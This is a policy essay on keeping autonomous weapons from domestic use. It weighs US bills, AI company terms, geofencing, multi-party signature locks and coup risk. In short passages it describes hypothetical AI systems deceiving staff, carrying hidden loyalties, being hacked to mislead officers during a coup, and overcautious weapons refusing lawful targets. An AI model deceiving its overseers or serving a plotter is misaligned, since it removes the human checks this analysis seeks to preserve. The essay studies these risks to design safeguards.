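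The bill's exceptions may undo much of this. They exempt unarmed platforms from the surveillance rules, which on a plain reading includes a camera drone over a protest. They also exempt autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", which could describe most surveillance software. Schiff is very unlikely to have intended this, since the same bill applies the rules to intelligence analysis. It looks like a drafting mistake, and the bill contains another error, a reference to a paragraph that does not exist.

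Schiff's rules on retasking are better. They would require a new review if a weapon's software, mission, targets or surroundings changed materially from those already approved. An honest department could not rely on a drone's approval for tank battles to use it against crowds. But the reviewers would be the same kind of officials as under Directive 3000.09, all of whom work for the secretary of defense or the president.

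Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* has no separate rule for domestic use. It would require the Pentagon's testing director to certify weapons that can attack without human supervision and to retest them after any significant software update.

### The annual defense bill

A military AI bill is most likely to become law as part of the annual National Defense Authorization Act. In June, Slotkin told NOTUS that she expected her proposal to be in the Senate committee's opening draft, which she took as a sign of bipartisan agreement (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*).

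The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on June 10. According to the Arms Control Association, that version mostly follows a bill by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed and includes substantial parts of Kelly's. It would write the Pentagon's existing review process into law, require that people can supervise and stop autonomous weapons, and set up a repository for reports of failures. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The wording on domestic surveillance is less specific than in the other Democratic proposals.

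The committee's version also assigns the Pentagon's testing office to check that these weapons work as expected. The Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funds by two thirds. Without enough funding, the checks could stop even if no one repeals the requirement.

A Senate motion to open debate on the bill failed on July 14, with 50 votes for and 46 against, because it needed 60 (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) still compared the Senate committee's version with the one the House had passed. Congress was still negotiating the act in early December, so the wording on AI may change.

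### Who would have protection

These texts define "domestic" differently. The table shows how each one applies to the earlier examples of a foreign student at a protest in the capital and an American living overseas.

| Surveillance rule | Foreign student in Washington | American in Paris |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's March 2 amendment | Not protected | Unclear, because the surveillance may not be "domestic" |
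| Slotkin's bill | Protected | Not protected |
| Gillibrand's bill | Protected only if the protest is the sole reason for the surveillance | Mostly not protected |
| Schiff's bill, if its exceptions do not apply | Protected | Partly protected, for example against purchases of personal data |

Slotkin's test depends on place, which is easier to apply because an analyst often knows where a phone is before knowing its owner's citizenship. Gillibrand's main rule depends on both place and person, so it protects the fewest people. Under this rule, a government trying to intimidate a protest movement could start with its foreign members, and would learn a lot about the citizens around them.

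### What the rules cover

| Rule | Surveillance at home | Detention or lethal force at home | Who may waive it | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's terms | No mass surveillance of Americans | No fully autonomous weapons, at home or abroad | Anthropic | Contract; the Pentagon rejected the terms |
| OpenAI's agreement | No intentional surveillance of U.S. persons | Law enforcement only where the law permits it; no separate rule for weapons | Both parties, by amendment | Safety software, company staff, termination |
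| Directive 3000.09 | None | Same weapons rules as abroad; nothing on detention | Deputy secretary of defense, for most of the review | Internal review |
| Slotkin's bill | Individual legal basis required | Human involvement in lethal weapons everywhere; no detention rule in her summary | The Pentagon, with written certification | Five-day notifications to Congress |
| Gillibrand's bill | Broad ban for U.S. persons, with exceptions | A person must decide; Congress must approve many autonomous weapons | No waiver clause | Certifications and notices to Congress |
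| Schiff's bill | Court order for location tracking, with wide exceptions | Commander must control force everywhere; no separate detention rule | No waiver clause | Reports to Congress; noncompliant systems must stop |
| Senate committee's defense bill | Some limits, less specific | Same human-judgment rule for force as abroad | No separate waiver reported | Testing office and incident repository |

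The waiver details for Slotkin's bill come from a Congress.wiki summary. Schiff's bill would require the secretary to immediately stop using any system that failed the initial review, but would also let the secretary send Congress a justification for continuing to use it while the department fixed the problem. Neither Schiff's bill nor Gillibrand's gives people under surveillance a new right to sue or sets a criminal penalty, so enforcement would depend mostly on the department reporting its own violations.

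### One human or several

None of these rules requires several independent people to approve each use of force at home, which the domestic-only reply depends on. They mostly require a human to be in control. This guards against a machine picking the wrong target, but not against a coup by a president, who also counts as a human in control.

Requiring a human to make the decision is a different aim from requiring more than one person to agree to it. In her summary, Slotkin would keep the decision to launch nuclear weapons "solely with the Commander in Chief, not machines". She is concerned that a machine might decide, but accepts that one person can. Schiff's bill likewise gives "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" over a weapon to a single designated commander. That makes it easier to find out who was responsible for a wrongful killing, but it doesn't require a second person's consent.

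In the earlier example, a president orders two hundred armed drones to clear a square. If an operator chooses each target, Gillibrand's bill would treat the drones as semi-autonomous, so Congress would not need to approve them. Somebody accountable would have to decide to use force, but the president could look for a commander willing to do it. Under Schiff's bill, three officials might have reviewed the drone model years earlier, but they would not have to approve this launch. If OpenAI's software helped plan the operation, the company might block that use or end the contract, but the drones could presumably fly without the software.

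The bills contain useful parts of a distributed veto. Gillibrand's bill would give Congress a say over a weapon's missions before it enters service, when a few weeks' delay would rarely lose a battle. Schiff's bill would require a judge's order to track one person's phone. Congress could require a judge's order and other approvals before the government used armed drones against a crowd. It would also have to extend the rule beyond the Pentagon, to agencies such as CBP.

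## Whether automated weapons can be confined to foreign use

A law requiring five signatures before armed drones fly over a crowd would protect nobody if the army could send other drones that the law doesn't cover. The domestic-only reply therefore needs its third premise, that a government cannot quickly redirect a force from foreign to domestic use. This was partly true of human armies, because redirecting a brigade takes many people and is hard to hide. Whether it holds for automated weapons depends on what engineers build into them and who may change it later.

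### A brigade and a drone fleet

Suppose a president wants to use a frontline force against protesters in the capital. The table compares a brigade of 4,000 soldiers with a fleet of 200 armed drones.

| Step | Brigade | Drone fleet | Who could notice the drone step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Passes through several levels of officers | Goes to a few operators and software staff | Those few people |
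| Movement | Trucks, trains or aircraft for thousands of people | A few cargo flights, or none if the drones are already nearby | Airport workers, drivers and residents, if anything has to move |
| New instructions | Officers tell every unit whom it faces and when it may shoot | Staff load a new map and new target rules into all the drones | Anyone allowed to inspect the software |
| Consent | Thousands of soldiers have to go along | A few operators have to go along | Almost nobody, unless an operator talks |

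In 1989, General Xu's superiors gave him two days to bring his army to Beijing, and crowds blocked its way when it arrived. Of the four steps for the drones, outsiders can easily see only the movement. A simple safeguard is therefore to keep short-range drones far from the capital, so that the army would have to ship them there. The safeguard works less well for long-range aircraft, as the border agency's flight from North Dakota to Minneapolis showed, and it weakens when a war ends and the fleet comes home.

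A change of software could also be made easier to detect. Forethought recommends taking a digital fingerprint of an AI model after training and keeping copies in several safe places. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the model. If a court and a legislative committee held the fingerprint of the foreign-use software, their inspectors could tell if anyone had changed the software on a drone. They would have to inspect the drones often, though, because a plotter might need the new software for only a day.

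Retasking a weapon for domestic use also takes more than loading a new map, because its targeting model may be inaccurate there. In an April 2026 report, ARI, a technology policy group, warned that the accuracy of targeting models falls unpredictably when conditions differ from their training data. For example, a model trained on aerial images of Houston would do badly over Russia or Germany. A drone trained to find tanks in open country would probably misjudge a crowd in a square. This might deter a government that wants to avoid a massacre, but it wouldn't stop the drone from operating. ARI says such systems give wrong answers with high confidence, whereas a confused soldier can at least ask what the mission is. The accuracy problem would also shrink as the army collected images of its own cities.

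### Location limits

A geofenced drone compares its position with a stored map and will not arm inside a forbidden area. This puts the location test into software. The drone doesn't need to identify the people below or have a radio link to a judge, so the limit would interfere little with its use in a foreign war.

A limit on where a drone can fire depends on accurate position data, and enemies in wartime try to confuse navigation systems. Designers must therefore decide whether the drone can fire when its position is uncertain. Preventing it from firing would let the enemy disarm it, while allowing it to fire would make the limit fail whenever the position is in doubt. For short-range drones, a position check before takeoff would avoid much of this problem, because a drone launched near a foreign front cannot reach the home capital.

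A country may need these weapons at home if somebody invades it. Forethought's proposed rule makes that exception, so somebody must be able to lift the limit on domestic use. Forethought also expects a ban on domestic use to have dangerous edge cases, and wants many independent parties to look for them before any military deploys the weapons.

Location limits in a drone's software can be easily removed. In January 2025, the commercial drone manufacturer DJI stopped blocking its American customers' drones from taking off in certain restricted areas and instead showed pilots a warning they could dismiss. This was lawful because no American law had required the block. A defense secretary could just as lawfully change the map that limits where a military weapon can operate, unless Congress wrote the limit into a statute.

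### Separate fleets and command networks

A state could give its foreign-use drones their own radios, codes and operators, so that a police chief or a rebellious general who took over the domestic control room could not command those drones. Forethought also favors buying military AI from several independent developers, because systems from a single source might share a flaw or a hidden loyalty.

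This assumes that different people control the two networks. In the United States, the president would control both, because the president commands the armed forces and directs the federal police agencies. Separation would still help against a rogue general, but the president could order the defense secretary to connect the two networks.

The United States once separated custody of its nuclear weapons in a similar way. For several years after the Second World War, a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, held the weapons, and the military could not take them without the president's permission. But the president needed only to give an instruction. Federal law lets the president direct civilian agencies to hand over nuclear weapons for whatever use the president considers necessary for national defense, according to a Brookings (2020) reference sheet on nuclear command.

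### Caps on the force one person commands

Forethought suggests putting junior officers in charge of small groups of autonomous weapons, so that a general could move a large force only through human subordinates. This would restore some of the need for subordinates' consent that automation removes.

Suppose an army has 10,000 drones and 200 officers, each allowed to command at most 50. A plotter who needs 500 drones has to win over ten officers. If 70 percent of the officers would refuse an unlawful order, 60 would still obey, six times as many as the plotter needs. A cap on drones per officer is therefore much weaker than a veto, because an officer who refuses withholds only 50 drones and cannot stop anyone else.

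However, the officers who refuse would still control 7,000 drones and could oppose the coup if they were willing to fight. Many might wait to see who wins. Forethought notes that 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and that only ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Small forces can succeed if others do not intervene, so a cap would have to be very low to make a coup impossible.

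Unless a statute set the cap on how many drones one person may direct, the defense department could raise it. The department would face steady pressure to do so, since one reason for buying drones is that a single person can direct many of them.

### AI trained to follow the law

A map or a cap works without anyone judging whether an order is legal. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose building that judgment into the machine, so that AI agents refuse both illegal orders and illegal ways of carrying out lawful ones. They call the alternative an "AI henchman", which is loyal to its boss and obeys the law only when getting caught would cause the boss trouble. Earlier writers mostly imagined translating a few rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI can now read statutes and court rulings directly, and could consult a lawyer in hard cases.

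They think this matters most in government, because a human official who breaks the law may face prison or a lawsuit and a machine does not. They imagine a prison warden who stops a prisoner's medicine as punishment, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner could sue a human warden, but would have nobody to sue if the warden were an AI system that had deceived the medical staff and the state had strong legal immunity. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) reports that few participants disputed that liability would deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials. The proceedings compare law-following AI to other safeguards that work in advance, such as injunctions and independent veto points.

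Training is less reliable than a lock. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that current methods give no strong guarantee that an advanced system will behave as intended, so they would require government systems to pass a test before deployment. Testing would help, but examiners can try only a sample of orders, and a skillful plotter would disguise the orders for a coup as routine.

It is also unclear whose reading of the law the machine should follow. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having it predict how a court would rule, but many rules that bind the executive branch never reach a court. Even a quick lawsuit may not settle the question in time. In the Los Angeles case, the appeals court first let Trump keep control of the National Guard and later ruled against him. A law-following drone assigned to that deployment could reasonably have predicted either result.

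The drone could instead follow the president's interpretation, as executive branch employees must, but then it would offer little protection against the president. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require systems that sometimes reject that interpretation. They also warn that one judge's ruling might change the behavior of every government system at once, so they suggest that randomly chosen panels of judges from around the country should hear such disputes first.

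*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many legal rules depend on intent, a concept that is hard to apply to an AI system. The Posse Comitatus Act punishes only willful violations, so a drone might have no clear way to determine whether its own conduct broke the Act.

Generals worry instead about overcautious weapons, which Lawfare notes might refuse to attack a lawful target and endanger their own side. And if a president lawfully invoked the Insurrection Act, a law-following drone would have no legal reason to refuse to police a city. Congress could reduce both problems by having the drone check whether the required people have signed an order, a narrower question that does not require interpreting the Insurrection Act.

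### What nuclear locks enforce

Nuclear weapons have had a lock of this general kind for decades. A permissive action link keeps a warhead from arming until somebody enters the correct code, as the defense publication War on the Rocks explains. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President John F. Kennedy decided to buy these devices for all nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands, including those for American forces. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2004) writes that they guard against enemy countries, terrorists, rogue or pressured American troops, and allies, who were the original reason for the devices.

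The president is missing from that list. Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, according to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025). This power rests largely on policy tradition going back to 1948, and the Defense Department reaffirmed it in 2024. The president does not need approval from Congress (Council on Foreign Relations, *Who Can Start a Nuclear War*). The lock prevents a colonel from using a weapon without the president's order, but once the president gives that order, the military is supposed to supply the codes.

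Bruce Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, argued that only major changes would restrain a president who wanted to use nuclear weapons first without apparent cause. The president still has this launch authority, although lawmakers have introduced bills to limit it and 61 percent of Americans were uncomfortable with it in a 2023 poll that Knight-Boyle cites. Kennedy told Denmark's foreign minister in December 1962 that there was no logical reason for the president to hold it, but that "History had given him this power."

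Permissive action links are good evidence that engineers can build a lock into a weapon and that a military will accept it, but not that a head of state will accept a lock that also restricts their own use of the weapon. Kennedy had good reason to want control over weapons on allied bases, and he gave up none of his own authority to get it.

The main defense of the president's sole authority is that missiles could arrive within minutes, leaving no time for a committee to decide. That argument hardly applies to bringing home a drone fleet intended for foreign use and deploying it against a crowd.

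### Keys that the president does not hold

A lock on domestic use would bind the president only if removing it required other people's approval. Each approver could have a digital signature, a code that only its holder can produce and that the weapon can check. Drones meant for foreign use would be built so that they could not arm at home. They would accept a domestic map or new domestic target rules only if, for example, a judge, two legislators from opposing parties, the defense minister and the most senior general had all signed.

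Requiring signatures at this stage mostly avoids the machine-speed objection. ARI considers autonomy most valuable where the enemy has cut communications, and a rule requiring remote approval for each strike would fail there. But approvers can decide on retasking before the drones take off, and a drone that stays abroad never needs their signatures. Approvers would also have more time to think, and a judge could take an hour to review a domestic mission. ARI warns that people who supervise fast weapons end up approving whatever the machine proposes, and it wants the law to guarantee them at least five seconds per decision.

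The keys work only if the approvers understand what they are signing, which is difficult if a software update contains hundreds of changes. Nobody else, including the manufacturer, can have another way to change the settings. The law must also prevent the president from issuing new keys to more agreeable people. If a statute required the keys, a president would need Congress to repeal the requirement, whereas a defense department could abolish it on its own if it were only department policy.

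Retasking the foreign fleet needs the same protection as domestic use. Suppose domestic use requires consent from five approvers, who decide independently and would each consent to an unlawful order half the time. The chance that all five consent is 0.5⁵, or 1 in 32 (about 3 percent). But if one of them can retask the foreign fleet alone, a plotter will ask only that person and succeed half the time. Doubling the number of approvers for the domestic fleet would cut the chance that they all consent to about 1 in 1,000, but the plotter would still have a 50 percent chance of retasking the foreign fleet.

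| Arrangement | Chance that the plotter gets armed drones |
|---|---|
| Five approvals for domestic use, with no way to retask the foreign fleet | 3% |
| Five approvals for domestic use, one signature for retasking | 50% |
| The same five approvals for both | 3% |
| As above, but in one case out of five all the approvers decide alike | 13% |
| As above, but three of the approvers always consent | 25% |
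| As above, but all five always follow the same person's lead | 50% |

The third row assumes that the plotter makes one request and that an approver who rejects it for one fleet also rejects it for the other. If the approvers judged each new request independently, ten requests would raise the chance from 3 percent to about 27 percent. A refusal should therefore stand for some time, and other approvers should hear about it.

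The last three rows show the risk when the approvers are not independent. They might all decide alike because they have seen the same false report of a foreign attack. If this happens in one case out of five, and they consent in half of those cases, the total risk is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1/32, or 12.5 percent. That is four times the original risk, although the approvers act independently in most cases. If the president can replace three of the five with loyalists, only two approvers still decide independently and the risk is 25 percent.

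None of the American rules and bills of 2026 would require such keys for retasking. The third premise is therefore false by default for automated weapons, because most of the steps that made it partly true for a brigade disappear. A legislature could make it much closer to true by requiring a location limit built into the weapons and keys held by people the president can neither appoint nor dismiss. In the example, this would probably exclude the defense minister and the general, leaving three independent approvers and a risk of about 13 percent.

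## Whether a veto on domestic force would be enough, and what it would cost

Even if a legislature required such keys for retasking, the domestic-only reply would still need its fourth and fifth premises, which are that a veto at home would block the main routes to seizing power and that it would weaken national defense only slightly.

### How few troops a coup needs

Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Some needed only a few battalions, usually of several hundred soldiers each, because the plotters kept other forces from intervening. Singh's *Seizing Power* covers 471 attempts from 1950 to 2000, about half of which failed. According to War on the Rocks, Singh rejects the idea that coups are decided by strength, like battles, or by popularity, like elections. Officers who see tanks outside the radio station mostly want to be on the winning side, so each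 tries to guess what the others will do. Plotters who convince them that the coup has already succeeded may not have to fight.

*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) models this guessing. Each potential participant gains *b* if the coup succeeds and loses *k* if it fails, so joining is worthwhile only if the chance of success is at least *k*/(*b* + *k*). When everyone has nearly perfect information about the regime's strength, the coup succeeds if it needs no more than a share *b*/(*b* + *k*) of potential participants to join. With equal gains and losses, that limit is one half.

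By the same logic, a small automated force that could not win alone could still make a coup succeed by changing what officers expect one another to do. Suppose a coup needs 60 percent of the army's strength, and officers stand to gain as much as they could lose. The coup fails because 60 percent is above the limit. Now suppose that drones that obey the plotter make up 30 percent of the army's strength. The plotter then needs only 30 of the remaining 70 points, or about 43 percent of the human force. That is below the limit, so the coup succeeds.

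This is only a model, and the laboratory experiments that Baker and colleagues cite gave limited support to predictions of this kind. Most datasets on real coups do not record how many people took part, so nobody can reliably say how small a typical successful force is. They show that coup attempts have become rarer while the success rate has stayed fairly steady.

The same guessing gives stable democracies some protection. *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* models officers who will join a coup only if others do. In the model, a regime that has survived earlier attempts can be safe even from very dissatisfied officers, because each expects the rest to stay loyal. A few hundred stolen drones would probably be less dangerous in such a country than in one where officers half expect a coup every year.

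Whether a coup succeeds can depend more on what other units do than on the size of the plot. In *Preventing Coups d'état*, De Bruin (2018) studied counterbalancing, in which rulers build rival forces, such as a presidential guard, to check the army. Counterbalancing made coups less likely to succeed, mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* explains that the rival forces fear a new regime would demote or disband them. But De Bruin warned in Hamilton College's interview *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic* that counterbalancing does not deter coup attempts, sometimes provokes them, and makes civil war more likely.

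These findings are mostly about coups against rulers. If the president is plotting the coup, a presidential guard would be serving the plotter, and resistance has to come from forces the president does not control, such as state or city police.

### Plots that begin abroad

A plotter can also build a force where the veto does not apply. Spain's Army of Africa gained its experience in a colonial war in Morocco, and many of its officers made their careers there. In July 1936 the army rebelled against the elected government. Sailors on much of the fleet overthrew their officers and tried to keep the rebels from crossing to the mainland, but German and Italian aircraft flew thousands of troops over. General Francisco Franco, who commanded the army, ruled Spain until 1975.

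In 1958, the French army forced a change of government by threatening to move troops from Algeria to the mainland. Officers in Algeria, who feared that Paris would give up the colony, backed a revolt there in May. Paratroopers took control of Corsica, and the army prepared to land near Paris. The government gave way before any landing, and on June 1 the National Assembly voted in Charles de Gaulle, the leader the officers wanted. A veto on domestic coercion would have covered this threat on paper, but people who make such threats don't ask a judge to approve them first. Algeria was also legally part of France, so a test based on location would have counted the troops as already home.

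A modern plotter could threaten the capital with armed drones kept on ships just offshore. A location lock that checked the target's position as well as the drone's would stop the drones from firing at the capital, but the threat might still work if legislators doubted the lock.

War also gives a leader cover for building a loyal force. Forethought warns that a head of state could abuse procurement rules to build a personal guard. Buying weapons is not a use of force, so nobody would have to ask the approvers for permission. A hacker would not ask them either. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state secretly attacks the country's own infrastructure, blames a foreign power, and uses the resulting emergency powers to remove the checks on the office.

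The fourth premise is therefore too strong. A veto on domestic force would block the quickest route for a president who already has a drone fleet, but it would leave several slower ones open.

### What a delay is worth

Defenders can reply that the veto would help even if it could not defeat a plot alone, because the plotter would have to either wait for signatures or visibly break the law, and both would give opponents time to organize. Research on coups makes this plausible. If officers are guessing what others will do and the plotter launches without signatures, they all learn at once that the order is unlawful.

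In April 1961 four retired generals seized Algiers to stop President de Gaulle from letting Algeria become independent. He went on television and radio and forbade soldiers to obey them. Conscripts in Algeria heard him on transistor radios, many refused to cooperate, and the coup collapsed within days. Three years earlier, the government had faced a revolt in the same place but could not count on the army or the police to resist it. Making a breach of the law obvious helps most when the people who notice it can act on it.

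Automation weakens this defense because a drone fleet has no conscripts to persuade. The alarm would have to reach people who could resist, such as police chiefs, other commanders or whoever holds an off switch. Forethought recommends hard-coded off switches for autonomous weapons, and AI systems that alert independent parties when somebody asks for help with a coup. The alarm would also need its own channel, because plotters could compromise a shared one. Forethought imagines them hacking an AI adviser that most of the military uses and having it tell every officer that the coup has already succeeded.

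### Fast defense on home soil

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases, some of them thousands of kilometers from the front, with drones hidden in trucks. The drones took off close to their targets, so a base commander who needed a judge's signature to shoot at them would have lost the aircraft on the base before the signature came.

Even one approval can take too long. On September 11, 2001, the order allowing pilots to shoot down hijacked airliners reached the air defense sector responsible for New York and Washington at 10:31 a.m., 28 minutes after the last of the four planes had crashed. Any veto on force at home therefore needs an exception for some kinds of defense, and the fifth premise holds only if that exception is narrow.

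The exception is easiest to keep narrow for weapons that can hit only missiles and aircraft with nobody aboard. Engineers can build that limit into an interceptor, and a president cannot use one to clear a crowd from a square. It would cover most missile attacks and the drones that Ukraine used. It would not cover hijacked airliners, which need a separate rule.

Invasion and sabotage are harder because the attackers are people, and somebody has to decide who they are. One solution is to let human soldiers, who can still refuse orders, respond at once, while automated weapons that can kill people wait for approval. This would delay little of the response today, but more of it in a future army with few human soldiers.

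The Insurrection Act shows the risk of loosely written exceptions. Executive Functions' *Trump Threatens to Invoke the Insurrection Act* criticizes the Act for setting no time limit and giving Congress no role. Bob Bauer, a former White House counsel, said on a Lawfare podcast (2024) that a protest that got out of control for three hours could arguably be enough to invoke it.

Presidents could also get around a narrow exception by claiming inherent power. Mirasola (2023), who disputes that such a power exists in peacetime, concludes that Trump relied on this claimed power in June 2020, when thousands of National Guard members went to Washington during the Black Lives Matter protests. A statute could specify that its exceptions are the only ones, but a president might still claim that the Constitution allows more.

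Requiring approval can also hurt the people a veto is meant to protect. On January 6, 2021, a crowd stormed the Capitol while Congress was certifying the presidential election. Mirasola writes that Major General William Walker, commander of the District's National Guard, considered sending soldiers to retake the building under another theory of inherent power. Walker later told senators that approval reached him three hours and 19 minutes after the Capitol Police chief asked for help.

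Under a distributed veto, a plotter who held one of the vetoes could block a rescue of the legislature by not responding to a request for consent. The legislature would therefore need its own guard, or the right to summon human soldiers without anyone else's consent.

The approvers would also become targets, because an enemy who killed one of them could disable part of the home defense. Letting any four of the five approve would fix this, but it would raise the plotter's chance in the earlier example from 3 percent to 19 percent. Naming a successor for each approver in advance would be safer.

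Armies also train at home, and troops cannot practice live fire with drones that will not arm there. The lock would therefore need to let drones arm at some firing ranges. If the president could add ranges to the list, the administration could create one around the capital, much as it turned border land into military bases. To prevent that, the legislature would have to set the list by statute.

With these arrangements, the fifth premise is close to true for force used against people, though not for air defense.

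### Approving the crossing

Many of the remaining problems become easier if the keys cover every part of a weapon's move from a foreign role to a domestic one. The approvers would have to consent before anyone changed the software, brought armed systems home ready to fire, or transferred them to a domestic agency or commander. Drones returning from a war would not need approval if they stayed locked.

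England adopted a rule of this general kind in 1689. King James II had camped an army on Hounslow Heath, near London, partly to intimidate the city. After he fled, the Bill of Rights made it illegal to raise or keep a standing army "within the kingdom in time of peace" without Parliament's consent. The king could still command an army abroad. Parliament enforced the rule mainly through the Mutiny Act, which let military courts punish deserters and mutineers. The act usually lasted only about a year, so a king who wanted a disciplined army had to keep asking Parliament to renew it.

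The rule restrained even a king with a large army just back from war. After peace with France in 1697, Parliament made William III cut his army in England to 7,000 men and send his Dutch guards home. He was angry enough to consider abdicating. The cuts also had a military drawback, because England had to rebuild its army quickly when war with France resumed in 1702.

The rule's weak point was the word "kingdom". In 1775 George III sent troops from Hanover, which he also ruled, to Gibraltar and Minorca without Parliament's consent. His critics called this illegal, and his ministers answered that neither place was part of the kingdom. The rule didn't protect the American colonists either, and the Declaration of Independence lists the standing armies kept among them in peacetime as a grievance.

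The US Constitution limits funding for the Army to two years at a time but sets no such limit for the Navy. Nunn (2024), in *Limiting the Military's Role in Law Enforcement*, attributes the difference to the framers' particular suspicion of land forces that a government might use at home. They were making an early distinction between dual-use forces, which can be used at home as well as abroad, and forces such as a navy, which cannot occupy an inland town.

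The funding limit would do little to restrain an army of machines. A 1904 government legal opinion held that the limit does not apply to military equipment, and in 1948 the attorney general relied on that opinion to approve open-ended funding for Air Force planes. Congress can therefore buy drones with money that never expires. Once the army owns a drone, it needs only power and spare parts to keep using it, whereas soldiers eventually go home if they aren't paid. For a limit to have the effect of the old Mutiny Acts, the drones' software would have to stop them from operating at home once permission expired.

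Congress probably has the power to require approval for the domestic use of military force. Nunn argues that the Constitution gives Congress, not the president, the main responsibility for regulating what the military does at home.

A harder legal question is who may hold the keys. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto, which had let one house of Congress overrule an executive decision without passing a law. Giving keys to individual legislators would probably be unconstitutional for similar reasons. Requiring a judge's approval has better precedents in the militia law of 1792 and the surveillance court.

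### Reform proposals

Nunn counts 26 statutes that let the American military enforce the law in some situation, including one to protect federal timber in Florida and another for islands once valued for their guano. A president can look for the least restrictive one. McCord's *Building Authorities for Domestic Use of the Military that Work* (2026) calls for a single modern statute with enforceable limits and judicial review. *Reforming the Insurrection Act to Guard Against Abuse* (2023) likewise proposes replacing the Insurrection Act with a law that defines the president's power more clearly and adds checks.

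Several proposals add a time limit. In 2024 a group that Bauer led with the law professor Jack Goldsmith for the American Law Institute recommended ending deployments after 30 days unless Congress renewed them. Senator Richard Blumenthal's Insurrection Act of 2025 would allow seven days. Both limits would greatly help against long deployments like the one in Los Angeles, but the time starts running only once the president has sent troops, and a coup may take less than a week.

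Braver (2026), in *Eliminating the Insurrection Act's Broadest Triggers and Deference*, proposes bolder reforms. He would stop presidents from invoking the Act solely because someone is obstructing the law, limit the claimed power to protect federal property and personnel, and end judges' deference to the president. Ending deference would take away much of the president's power to classify, but a ruling may still come too late if troops have already arrived. A drawback of dropping the obstruction trigger is that presidents would lose a power Eisenhower relied on in Little Rock.

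These proposals could be combined with a requirement for approval before a military force used abroad could be used at home. A judge would have to consent first, and the consent would expire after seven days unless Congress extended it.

### Three designs compared

| Design | Speed abroad | Protection at home | Dependence on the power to classify |
|---|---|---|---|
| One veto for all force | Poor, except where approvers can authorize operations in advance | Strong, and covers forces based abroad | Low, because the same rule applies whatever the label |
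| Veto on domestic use only | Full | Weak if someone can retask the foreign force | High, because someone must classify each operation |
| Veto on the crossing | Full while forces stay abroad | Strong against retasking, but none against forces already at home | Medium, because someone must define a crossing, but can do so in advance |

A single veto over all force would protect citizens best, but the machine-speed objection applies to it. A veto on the crossing from foreign to domestic use depends less on honest labels than a veto on domestic use alone, because inspectors can check whether a drone has arrived, changed hands or received new software without deciding whether a crowd is an insurrection.

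Requiring approval to bring weapons home from abroad would not restrain weapons that have always been at home, so it has to be combined with a veto on domestic use. Otherwise, a president could avoid that requirement by basing armed drones near the capital from the start and calling them air defense. The law could prevent this by requiring approval before any automated weapon that can kill people is made ready to fire on national territory, whatever its official mission and whichever agency owns it.
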